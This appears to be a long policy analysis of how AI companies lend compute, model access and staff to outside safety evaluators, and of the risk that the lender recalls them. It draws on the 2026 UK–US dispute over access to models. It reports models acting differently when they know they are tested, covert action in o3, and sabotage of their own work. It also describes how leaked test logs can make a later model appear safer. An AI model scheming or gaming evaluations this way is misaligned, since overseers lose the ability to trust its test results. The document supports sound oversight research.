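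The security argument has some merit. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A company that shares its most valuable secrets with a small nonprofit also has to worry about the nonprofit's defences. But this is a much better reason for company laptops, on-site work and careful vetting than for a list of approved interviewees, because an evaluator who has passed the company's checks doesn't become a greater security risk by talking to an engineer who isn't on the list.

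Anthropic's agreement also makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. Anthropic has much the same secrets to protect and the same rivals, yet a month before OpenAI announced its pilots, it gave METR broad internal access and a right to publish without approval. OpenAI can fairly say that such relationships take time to build, since Anthropic's agreement followed several earlier projects with METR, but OpenAI had also worked with METR for years.

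It should become clear in early 2027 whether this is a first phase. By then OpenAI and METR should have settled the scope of the broader monitoring review, and Transluce is due to return with access to more models and to the reasoning behind release decisions. Apollo's reports will also contain the first public evidence of how often OpenAI refuses to confirm what its employees say.

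## How lent compute and model credits are controlled

A "contribution of compute" can mean hardware, time on another company's cloud, an account on the lender's own machines, or model credits, and these give the lender very different amounts of control. For example, when Apollo's evaluators test an unreleased model at OpenAI, they will probably use OpenAI's machines, and the owner of a machine can usually see what runs on it. An evaluator with its own chips doesn't have this problem.

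### Four kinds of compute contribution

An oversight body has the most control when the donor provides hardware. Once the chips are in the body's own building, the donor can't monitor them, ration them or turn them off, though the body has to pay for electricity, cooling and engineers. The body also needs models to run on the chips. It can use models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are public, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and nobody else can change its copy. To test a company's private model, it still needs the weights from that company or access to the company's systems.

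A lender can instead pay for time on a third company's cloud. The cloud company knows how much the evaluator uses and when, enforces the account's limits and can close the account. Its administrators could read unprotected data, though contracts usually forbid this. The lender can stop paying, but it may see little more than an invoice.

An evaluator with an account on the lender's machines can run its own code alongside the model. This lets an outsider study the internals of an unreleased model without moving the weights. It also gives the lender's administrators the technical ability to read the evaluator's files, limit its use of chips, replace the model and close the account.

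Model credits give an evaluator access only to a model's outputs. The evaluator sends prompts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and the company runs the model on its own machines and returns the outputs. The company can see every prompt and output unless it and the evaluator have agreed otherwise.

| Contribution | Who can see the work | Who sets limits | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
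|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware handed over | The oversight body | The oversight body | The oversight body, for models it holds | The oversight body |
| Time on a third party's cloud | The oversight body, and partly the cloud company | The cloud company, within what the lender pays for | The oversight body, for models it installs | The cloud company, or the lender by not paying |
| Account on the lender's machines | The oversight body and the lender | The lender | The lender | The lender |
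| Model credits | The oversight body and the lender | The lender | The lender | The lender |

The table shows what each party is technically able to do, which depends on who runs the machines. A contract can forbid a lender from reading an evaluator's files, but the evaluator can rarely check whether the lender complies.

### What companies have pledged

The largest recent pledge went to a research body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government announced on 24 October 2026. The lab is an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will contribute £100 million and two AI companies up to £200 million. OpenAI promised £100 million in compute and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic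 promised up to £100 million in model credits, with model access and dedicated technical support.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' £200 million is cash. So up to two-thirds of the lab's announced £300 million can pay for AI but not for biologists or freezers. The Cabinet Office didn't say how long the lab has to spend the credits, or how much of OpenAI's share is compute.

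OpenAI will provide model access through a programme for partners it trusts. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it offered its GPT-Rosalind model to people developing countermeasures and to government bodies working on public health and biodefence. A lender that admits only trusted partners has a say over who uses the loan as well as how much they use.

The biosecurity pledge shows that AI companies will lend on a large scale to research that improves their reputation and poses little threat to them, but not that they would lend as much to an organisation whose job is to find fault with them. The two kinds of work could overlap, though, because the lab's research covers biological risks that AI makes worse. If its scientists found that an OpenAI model made it easier to build a pathogen, they would be criticising the source of a third of the lab's announced resources.

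The same day, the government promised an extra £120 million to AISI, which does test these companies' models, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. AISI can spend this money on any company's models or on staff.

Ten days earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had pledged compute for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia values the donation at $250 million over five years and will deliver it through British cloud companies in its partner programme. Most of it will go to the wider research community, with a portion for Imperial College London and for two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the support as capacity rather than grant payments.

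The amount of computing capacity $50 million buys depends on the price. At $2 per chip-hour, it buys 25 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,850 chips for a year. At $4, it buys half as much. Researchers could plan better if Nvidia promised a fixed number of chip-hours.

Nvidia is a less awkward lender for safety research than OpenAI or Anthropic, because the researchers will mostly study other companies' models and will get their compute through a cloud company. Nvidia still has an interest, since the companies that build advanced AI are among its biggest customers. Cloud time also doesn't give researchers access to those customers' unreleased models.

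AISI's Alignment Project offers researchers both money and compute. By February 2026 it had over £27 million available for alignment research, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists access to compute among the project's benefits but doesn't state the amount or the supplier. Amazon Web Services, a cloud company that supports the project, is an obvious candidate. The compute is for alignment research, so the researchers who receive it aren't necessarily checking on its supplier.

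The compute that OpenAI will supply to Apollo and Transluce is more relevant to oversight than any of these pledges, but the public knows less about it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an amount for either organisation. The most likely form is an account on OpenAI's own machines, because the unreleased models are there.

### What a credit buys

Suppose an evaluator runs a test 1,000 times, and each run produces 2 million output tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). At $20 per million tokens, the 2 billion tokens cost $40,000 in credits.

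If the company then cuts its price by 20%, to $16 per million tokens, the same test costs $32,000. Alternatively, the evaluator can spend the whole $40,000 on 2,500 million tokens, enough for 1,250 runs, which is 25% more than before. If the price instead rises to $25, the $40,000 covers only 800 runs. A company that sets its own prices therefore also controls how much testing its past credits can buy.

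The number of runs matters most when the behaviour is rare. If a model sabotages its work in one run out of 1,000, the chance that 1,000 runs include no sabotage is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,250 runs, it falls to about 29%.

A real bill would be higher, because companies also charge for the text a model reads. An AI agent may reread its instructions and earlier steps every time it acts. If the agent read 20 million tokens per run at $2 per million, the reading would add $40,000.

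A credit's face value usually exceeds what it costs the lender. If electricity and wear on the chips come to $5 per million tokens, the $40,000 of credits costs the company $10,000, provided that the chips would otherwise be idle. If paying customers are waiting for those chips, every credit used displaces a sale, and the true cost may approach $40,000. The lender therefore has the most reason to slow the evaluator down when its machines are busiest, because credits cost it the most then. Unspent credits cost the lender nothing, but the publicly announced total still includes them.

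Anthropic earns nothing when an evaluator spends OpenAI credits, so it has no reason to accept them. OpenAI could cover a test of Claude only by paying Anthropic's bill, which would mean giving money instead of credits. Cloud companies that resell several developers' models are a partial exception, since their credits may cover any model in their catalogues. But those catalogues won't include the unreleased models that evaluators most want to see.

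Model credits from one developer can distort comparisons between companies. An evaluator with $1 million in credits from one developer and $50,000 in cash for everything else will naturally build and debug its tests on that developer's models. It may well find more faults in those models simply because it tested them more, and a rival that gave nothing could appear safer as a result.

### One evaluation from request to result

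Suppose a government testing institute plans 1,000 runs to measure how often an unreleased model from the hypothetical company Larch sabotages its own work.

The institute first has to ask Larch, which decides whether and when to allow the test. AI companies generally regard this as their choice. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its member firms' practice, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer judges which times and depths those are. Larch also learns from the request, before the test begins, what the institute is looking for.

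Larch then opens an account. In many industries, such accounts expire after an agreed period and give access only to the information an outsider needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends both precautions to AI companies. They are sensible, but a fixed expiry date can leave evaluators no time to rerun a test that crashes near the end. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

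The account limits how many tokens the institute can generate per minute. If Larch allows 200,000 output tokens a minute, the institute's 2,000 million tokens take 10,000 minutes, or almost seven days without a pause. An institute with one week would have almost no time to correct a mistake. It might therefore do only 250 runs, which would raise its chance of missing a one-in-1,000 behaviour from 37% to 78%. This could happen without anyone at Larch intending it, because the limit could be the default for new accounts.

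The model may also change, because Larch is still training it. The version the institute tests may differ a lot from the one Larch eventually releases. A change during the test would be worse. If the first 500 runs used a version that sabotages its work 4% of the time, and the last 500 used one that does so 2% of the time, the institute would report 3%, which is wrong for both versions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that results can also change with settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. It adds that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. Larch could help by freezing one version under a fixed label and keeping it available after the release.

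As safeguards, companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful prompts and answers. A cyberattack test might succeed 2% of the time with the filters on, as they are for customers, and 40% of the time with them off, which shows what someone could do after getting round them. Both figures can be accurate, but a reader who sees only the first may think the model is harmless. The institute therefore has to know which filters were running, and it often has to rely on Larch for that information.

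Larch's automatic defences can also interfere by accident. A safety test looks a lot like an attack, so they might block some prompts or suspend the account. If the institute's software counts a blocked answer as good behaviour, the model will appear safer than it is. Larch's engineers might also have to read the suspicious prompts before restoring the account, and would then know what was in the test.

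Larch's logs can expose the test even if nothing goes wrong, because they may contain every prompt. Suppose the institute reuses 500 scenarios for each new model, and the current model misbehaves in 50 of them (10%). Someone at Larch later adds the logs to the next model's training data, and that model learns to behave well in 200 of the scenarios, including 20 of the 50 it would otherwise have failed. It misbehaves in the other 30 (6%), so the institute would report an improvement, even if the new model behaved as badly as the old one in every situation that wasn't in the logs.

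Finally, the institute has to take its data away. If it used credits, it already has the model's answers. If it worked on Larch's machines, Larch can decide which files leave, and this control is separate from any right Larch has over what the institute publishes. A company has good reason to hold back instructions for making a weapon. But if only the final scores leave, nobody outside can check the scoring, and the Frontier Model Forum says replication often reveals errors in how the original testers ran or scored a test.

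### Deeper access and less privacy

An evaluator could avoid many of these problems by not using the lender's machines, but it would learn less about the model. Charnock and colleagues divide outside access into three levels.

The first proposed level, AL1, is black-box access, in which an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. It would also include such things as checkpoints, versions without safety training, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and a way to turn the filters on and off. Companies would also provide basic information about training and safeguards.

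AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets evaluators train the model further on their own data, change how it selects tokens, and see the token probabilities. Further training can reveal abilities that safety training has hidden.

AL3 is white-box access, which lets an evaluator read and alter the model's internal states while it runs and get a detailed breakdown of its training data. Charnock and colleagues believed in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried this on a closed model. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI's training runs, which OpenAI announced ten months later, seems to come close.

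The authors think the three levels correspond to three standards in the EU code, which accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or more innovative methods. They admit that the code can be read in other ways. They also consider AL2 clearly within companies' reach already, so a company would find it hard to justify offering only prompts and answers after a big jump in a model's abilities.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) provides evidence that deeper access changes results. In an experiment with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove passages about whether it was being tested. Its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator limited to ordinary prompts couldn't have edited the reasoning, and might have taken 13.2% as the model's normal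 rate.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't always enough. Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned being tested at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the rule is sound, because a company that uses a method in its own safety tests has little basis for calling it irrelevant to outside tests.

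Deeper access is riskier for the lender. Someone who sees token probabilities can work out parts of a model's design, and someone with a version that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack. So companies keep the weights on their own servers, and Charnock and colleagues recommend logging who connected, which files they opened and what they did.

Those records would help Larch catch a thief, but they would also show it every step of the institute's investigation, including which suspicions the institute pursued or dropped. An evaluator that uses only credits reveals its prompts to Larch. One that analyses a model on Larch's machines also reveals its methods, so more thorough evaluators tend to have less privacy.

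Some tests can't run on a company's machines. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessors are particularly helpful in classified fields where companies lack data or expertise. A government with secret knowledge about biological weapons won't want to put it on a server that a private company controls.

Charnock and colleagues deal mainly with the lender's side of this conflict. Their safeguards would protect Larch fairly well but leave the institute relying on Larch's promise not to look at its logs. One safeguard, separation of duties, could also protect the institute. Larch could let a small security team read the logs after an alarm, keep them from everyone who trains or defends the model, and delete them after a fixed period. This wouldn't stop a dishonest company, but it would make an accident like the one with the 500 scenarios much less likely.

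### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. In principle, it lets a company and an evaluator combine their secrets without showing them to each other.

Larch and the institute would agree on a program that runs the test and releases only certain results. The processor would load the program and sign a statement containing the program's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Both sides would compare this fingerprint with the one they expected. Larch would then send the key that decrypts its weights, and the institute would send the key that decrypts its scenarios. The program would run the test and release the scores without revealing the scenarios to Larch or the weights to the institute.

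An enclave could also prove that the weights didn't change during the 1,000 runs. But it can't prove that Larch supplied the right weights, so Larch could load a tamer version of its model from the start. The institute could detect this if Larch also ran its public service in enclaves and published the fingerprint of the weights used there. For a model that Larch used only internally, the institute would have no published fingerprint to compare against.

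The agreed program also limits what the institute can learn. Evaluators often learn most by following up a strange result, but they may not see one if the enclave releases only scores. Releasing more would let the institute investigate, but it would also make Larch's secrets easier to reconstruct. Tests of AI agents are even harder to keep private, because an agent that browses the web sends traffic out of the enclave.

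Both sides also have to trust the company that made the processor, and researchers have broken such protections before. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient on very large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale, and note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Apollo Research expects sensitive tests to happen in isolated environments but leaves the technical details to future research. Larch could also turn off the enclave's power, because the enclave would still be in Larch's building.

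### Independently held logs

A log kept by someone other than Larch would be simpler to set up. It could record the model version label, the settings, the number of tokens, and the time of every error or suspension. If each entry included a fingerprint of the one before, people could detect changes to old entries. The log could leave out the prompts to protect the test.

Such a log would settle some disputes. If Larch said that the institute had simply run out of time, the log might show that Larch had suspended the account for three of its five days, or that a filter had come on halfway through. It would be best for a third party to keep the log, because Larch could accuse the institute of inventing entries if the institute kept it alone.

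The log will be wrong, though, if Larch's system sends it wrong information, such as reporting "version 7" while running version 8. The institute can make a rough check by sending the same 200 prompts every morning and comparing the answers with the previous day's. If about 10 normally differ and one morning 90 do, something has probably changed. But AI models can give different answers to the same prompt even when nobody has altered them, so the institute could miss a small change. If it did detect a large one, it still couldn't tell whether Larch had altered the model, a filter or a setting.

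## What happens when the home organisation takes its resources back

A good log might prove that a lender cut an evaluation short, but the evaluation would still be over. Lenders may seldom have to do this, though, because an evaluator who knows that the lender can end the loan has a reason to avoid provoking the lender.

Suppose an evaluator is three weeks into a 12-week study at the hypothetical company Larch. She expects the tests planned for the remaining nine weeks to be worth 10 points on some scale of public benefit. Then she notices a hint that Larch has been ignoring its own safety rules. Following it up would add 4 points, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that Larch would respond by ending her access, and she would then lose the 10. She expects to gain 4 and lose 5, so she leaves the hint alone. If she had put the chance at 30%, she would have expected to lose only 3 and would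 have followed it up.

She isn't biased towards Larch, and Larch hasn't threatened her. She could also save the hint for her last week, when she has little left to lose, but then she would have only a few days for the study's most important question.

Outsiders can hardly detect when an evaluator is being cautious for fear of recall, because the recall never happens. If a company has never thrown out an evaluator, that may be because it is very tolerant or because its evaluators are very careful.

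### Authority on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can give a subordinate the formal right to decide. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that this is impossible inside an organisation, because the boss can always overturn the subordinate's decision. On this view, the boss lends decision rights but still owns them. The subordinate has only the boss's promise not to interfere, and that promise holds only while the boss has more to lose than to gain by breaking it.

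In simplified form, suppose that breaking the promise ends a cooperation worth *V* to the boss in every later period, and that the boss discounts the future at a rate *r* per period. The loss is then

*V*/(1 + *r*) + *V*/(1 + *r*)² + *V*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *V*/*r*.

The boss keeps the promise as long as the one-time gain from breaking it is at most *V*/*r*.

Suppose outside testing is worth £2 million a quarter to Larch, in better safeguards and public trust, and Larch discounts the future at 5% a quarter. The present value of that benefit, *V*/*r*, is then £40 million. Larch would let an evaluation continue if stopping it before it produced an unwelcome finding would save only £10 million, but would end the loan if stopping it would save £100 million, perhaps because the finding would delay a major release.

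So the promise fails for the findings that matter most. Larch's record is only weak evidence against this, because a company can in good faith tolerate dozens of embarrassing findings that cost it £10 million each and still break its promise at the first one that costs £100 million.

The £40 million figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. If there is a 10% chance each quarter that the relationship will end for some other reason, such as a change of ownership, future cooperation is worth only £12 million to Larch. And the calculation assumes that evaluators never come back after a broken promise, though an evaluator that depends on access to Larch's models may well return. If evaluators stayed away for only a year, Larch would lose about £7 million, so even a £10 million gain would be enough reason to break the promise.

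Baker and colleagues also show that the temptation is affected by what the boss knows. Larch can't be tempted to stop a finding it hasn't heard about, so an evaluator has good reason to keep early results to herself, though this is hard to do on Larch's own machines.

### The chance of finishing

A lender may also take its resources back for reasons unrelated to the findings, such as a budget cut or a sudden shortage of chips. This makes evaluations harder to plan. If the chance of recall is 5% each week, independent of other weeks, a 12-week evaluation has about a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of finishing uninterrupted.

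Shorter studies are much more likely to finish. A four-week study finishes with probability 0.81, so the evaluator would be wise to run her most important tests first and write up results every month. Unfortunately, fear of recall encourages her to do the opposite.

A second lender helps if either lender could support the whole evaluation alone. Each has a 0.46 probability of taking its resources back before the 12 weeks are over. If their decisions are independent, the probability that both do so is 0.46 × 0.46, or about 0.21, so the probability that at least one stays for the full 12 weeks is about 0.79.

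The gain disappears if one authority can stop both lenders and causes all the recalls. The two loans then survive or fail together, so the probability is 0.54 again. The table also includes a mixed case, in which roughly half of each lender's weekly risk comes from the shared authority.

| Arrangement | Chance of finishing 12 weeks |
|---|---|
| One lender | 0.54 |
| Two independent lenders, either one enough | 0.79 |
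| Two lenders, half the risk from a shared authority | 0.69 |
| Two lenders, all the risk from a shared authority | 0.54 |
| Two independent lenders, both needed | 0.29 |

The last row describes many real evaluations. An evaluator who borrows staff from one organisation and a model from another needs both, so the second loan adds a risk without protecting against the loss of the first.

### The dispute over British access in 2026

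AISI, the British testing institute, has always depended on developers' goodwill. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to at a summit the previous November. By 2026 its position was much stronger. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had early access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models.

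That month the US government showed that it could restrict access too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order that gave the government voluntary access to new models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Ten days after the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos because officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the models' safeguards. One peer told the Lords that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models from the global market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relayed a report from the Financial Times.

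In July, MLex reported, the Commons science committee concluded that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Some British officials suspected Washington had asked for this, but had no confirmation. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access, at home and abroad, as soon as possible.

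AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, explained the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, he relayed Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another passage, in which he credited AISI's "trusted relationships" for its access to models that represent big jumps in capability. The published extracts contain no criticism of Anthropic, which could mean that AISI feared losing more access or that it had nothing to complain about.

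Politico then reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Two days earlier the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

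The official's claim makes it more likely that Washington was behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, but doesn't prove it. The claim is also a little hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

OpenAI and Anthropic were separate lenders and fierce rivals, so a quarrel between AISI and one of them wouldn't normally affect the other. However, one White House office could ask both to stop, and having a second lender doesn't help in that case. Google wasn't named in the reported request, but it is also an American company, so a policy that covers every new frontier model would presumably reach it.

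The same office may also influence the American testers, since its head, Sean Cairncross, was due to oversee senior staff of CAISSI. If British testing has to wait for CAISSI's, how long it waits depends on how fast that small centre can work.

Politico's report, relayed at length in enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, described OpenAI and Anthropic as having to choose between withholding models from Britain's AISI and displeasing the White House. Baker and colleagues' model suggests they would withhold the models. Anthropic had lost weeks of foreign business in June, and avoiding a repeat was almost certainly worth more to it than a few quarters of cooperation with AISI.

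Nothing in the reports suggests that an AISI finding provoked the request. The episode is therefore good evidence that a third party can interrupt several loans at once, but weak evidence that lenders recall resources to punish evaluators.

### What Britain got back

The interruption was short. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The same month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

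In the statement The Indian Express quoted, he named only one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So the announcement didn't show that AISI had received the OpenAI and Anthropic models at the centre of the dispute, or that it ever tested Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access to any model beyond that one, so the public has no official account of what the government got back.

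Late testing is also less useful than early testing. In 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers early versions of its safeguards and used their findings to improve the safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review can still find problems, but not in time for the company to change the safeguards before launch.

Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He based his confidence on conversations with the Americans and didn't announce any binding agreement. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to work with AISI and offering its help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

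### Sierra Leone in 2000

The UN suffered a much larger recall in Sierra Leone. In May 2000, rebels there took about 500 of its peacekeepers hostage. In September, a confidential memo by the mission's force commander, the Indian general Vijay Jetley, leaked to the press. In it, he accused senior Nigerians in the mission of undermining him and suggested that the Nigerian army was more interested in diamonds than in peace. Nigeria denied this and wanted him removed.

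India announced later that month that it would withdraw its roughly 3,000 troops. Jordan followed in October with about 1,800. The two contingents made up more than a third of the force. The memo's role in India's decision is uncertain, but the quarrel clearly made it harder for the Indians to stay.

The mission survived. The two contingents left in stages over several months, and other countries, notably Bangladesh and later Pakistan, supplied replacements. In March 2001 the Security Council raised the force limit from 13,000 to 17,500 troops, and the main disarmament campaign ended in January 2002.

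The UN had two advantages that an AI evaluator usually lacks. It had months to prepare, and a battalion from Pakistan could do much the same job as one from India. An evaluator who loses access to an unreleased OpenAI model can't replace it with one from Anthropic, because the evaluator was studying how OpenAI's model behaves.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The team was part of OpenAI, so no outside body lost anything it had borrowed. But the team depended on the company's continued willingness to share its chips, as an outside borrower would.

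Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. By then, OpenAI had disbanded the team.

It is difficult to prove that OpenAI broke the promise, because less than one of the four years had passed and the pledge had no public schedule. OpenAI could have claimed that it would supply most of the compute later. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, since if a company's compute quadruples, 20% of the old stock is only 5% of the new one. Still, disbanding the team made it very unlikely that the rest would reach the people OpenAI had promised it to.

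A home organisation can withhold compute by delivering it slowly, without recalling any. An oversight body should therefore ask for a fixed number of chip-hours each month, so that it can notice the first missed delivery instead of waiting four years to find out.

### Safeguards against recall

A notice period is the simplest protection. If Larch must give four weeks' notice, a 12-week evaluation fails only if the notice arrives in the first eight weeks, so the chance of finishing rises from 0.54 to 0.66. Three months' notice, as in the European Commission's secondment rules, would cover the whole study. But those rules make an exception for the employer's essential interests, and in June the US government apparently considered 90 minutes' notice sufficient. Access can also deteriorate during the notice period, so the agreement should fix the tokens per minute and the model version.

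A completion guarantee goes further, because the lender promises not to withdraw once the work has begun. The promise alone doesn't change Larch's calculation, but a financial penalty can. If Larch would forfeit a £50 million deposit by stopping early, its limit rises from £40 million to £90 million. That still isn't enough for the £100 million finding, which needs a deposit of at least £60 million. Larch might prefer to promise not to release the model until the evaluation is complete. Stopping the evaluation would then delay the release that Larch wanted to protect. If Larch uses the model only internally, it would have to promise to suspend that use instead, which is a lot to ask.

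Neither protection fully removes the evaluator's fear, because she usually wants to come back, and Larch can fully honour its guarantee and still not invite her next year.

Compute that the lender has already paid for on a third company's cloud is much harder to take back. Baker and colleagues' argument that the only reliable way to give up a decision right is to give up the asset that carries it suggests why. Once Larch has paid a cloud company for a million chip-hours in the evaluator's name, Larch can't shut them off. Nvidia's pledge of five years of support to British researchers comes close to this, but Nvidia could still stop partway. Prepayment also doesn't secure access to a private model, and a government may have power over the cloud company as well. An evaluator who wants protection from Washington should probably rent chips located in her own country and owned by a company there.

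Published reasons make a recall more damaging to the lender's reputation. In the British dispute, the public learned of the White House's request from unnamed sources, and Anthropic said who had Mythos 5.1 without fully explaining why others didn't. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration had also declined to publish its AI security framework, although organisations on the left and the right asked for it. Without published reasons, people couldn't tell whether AISI faced a delay of a few weeks or permanent exclusion.

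Britain had contributed to the confusion in January 2026, when Narayan declined to tell MPs which companies' models AISI tested before release, because the government doesn't give a "running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If nobody knows which models AISI normally receives, a company can quietly stop sending its own. Every quarter, AISI could publish the names of the released models it tested beforehand and those it asked for but didn't get. This would reveal very little about the tests. The second list would be meant to discourage companies from withholding models, since they might dislike having their models on it.

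Requiring a lender to give reasons for a recall does little if it can simply cite "security", which fits almost any recall. The lender should at least have to say what kind of problem arose, when it expects to restore access, and whether it knew of any unwelcome finding when it decided.

Borrowing from several lenders gives good protection against losing staff and ordinary compute, provided that the lenders answer to different authorities. Before relying on this, an evaluator should ask who could stop each loan with a single phone call. Three American developers and an American cloud company may count as one lender, because all four answer to the US government. For research that doesn't need a company's private model, a downloaded open-weight model is a useful reserve because nobody can recall it.

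### The case for keeping recall

Abolishing recall would be a mistake. If an attacker steals an evaluator's password, the company has to close the account within minutes and cannot wait four weeks. The same is true if an evaluator uses a model without safeguards to attack a real target. An evaluation can also go wrong when everyone behaves well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test, and whoever runs such a test must be able to shut it down at once.

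The White House's stated reason for its request had some merit. A model that is very good at finding security holes is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed theirs, and every additional copy or account gives thieves another chance to get access. A short head start for American defenders is defensible, though it would have been easier to justify with a published time limit.

The right to recall staff also protects oversight when the home organisation is the evaluator. If OpenAI broke its agreement with Apollo, Apollo's strongest response would be to recall its six people and say why. If a contract forced them to stay, they would be lending their names to work they no longer trusted.

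In most emergencies, however, the lender needs only to pause the loan, not end it. Larch could freeze an account immediately but keep the evaluator's files and the exact version of the model. It could explain the freeze within two days to someone both sides trust, and add the lost time to the end of the study. A 12-week evaluation with three such pauses would finish a week late. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in a RUSI report on secure outside evaluation, urge companies and governments not to let security concerns impede safety-critical tests. They also recommend a shared vocabulary for levels of access. A worried lender could then move an evaluator down a level, for example from studying a model's internal states to sending it prompts, without shutting her out.

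Someone other than Larch has to be able to decide that the emergency is over, or the pause could last for ever. An arbitrator could decide this in a dispute between Larch and a testing institute. But no arbitrator they appoint could overrule a government that told Larch to stop, so AISI would need a promise from Washington as well as from the companies.

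## Who is responsible when lent staff or systems cause harm

Freezing an account stops a test that has gone wrong, but by then it may have harmed someone uninvolved. Suppose Ines, the researcher Larch has lent to a standards body, carelessly aims a test at the wrong address and knocks a hospital's booking system offline for a day. The hospital can sue Ines, but she probably couldn't pay, so it will want to know whether to claim from Larch, which employs her, from the standards body, which set the task, or from both.

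Employers usually have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. In a 2012 case the UK Supreme Court listed the reasons for it: the employer is more likely than the worker to have money or insurance, the worker acts on the employer's behalf and as part of its business, and the employer created the risk by giving out the work and has some control over the worker. When a worker is on loan, some of these reasons apply to one organisation and some to the other. Larch may have the money, for example, while the standards body created the risk by ordering the test.

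### A crane driver and a fitter's mate

The leading English case on lent workers is *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 1946. The harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The stevedores told the driver what to lift, and he injured a man by driving the crane carelessly. The hire contract treated the driver as the stevedores' employee, but the judges held the board liable.

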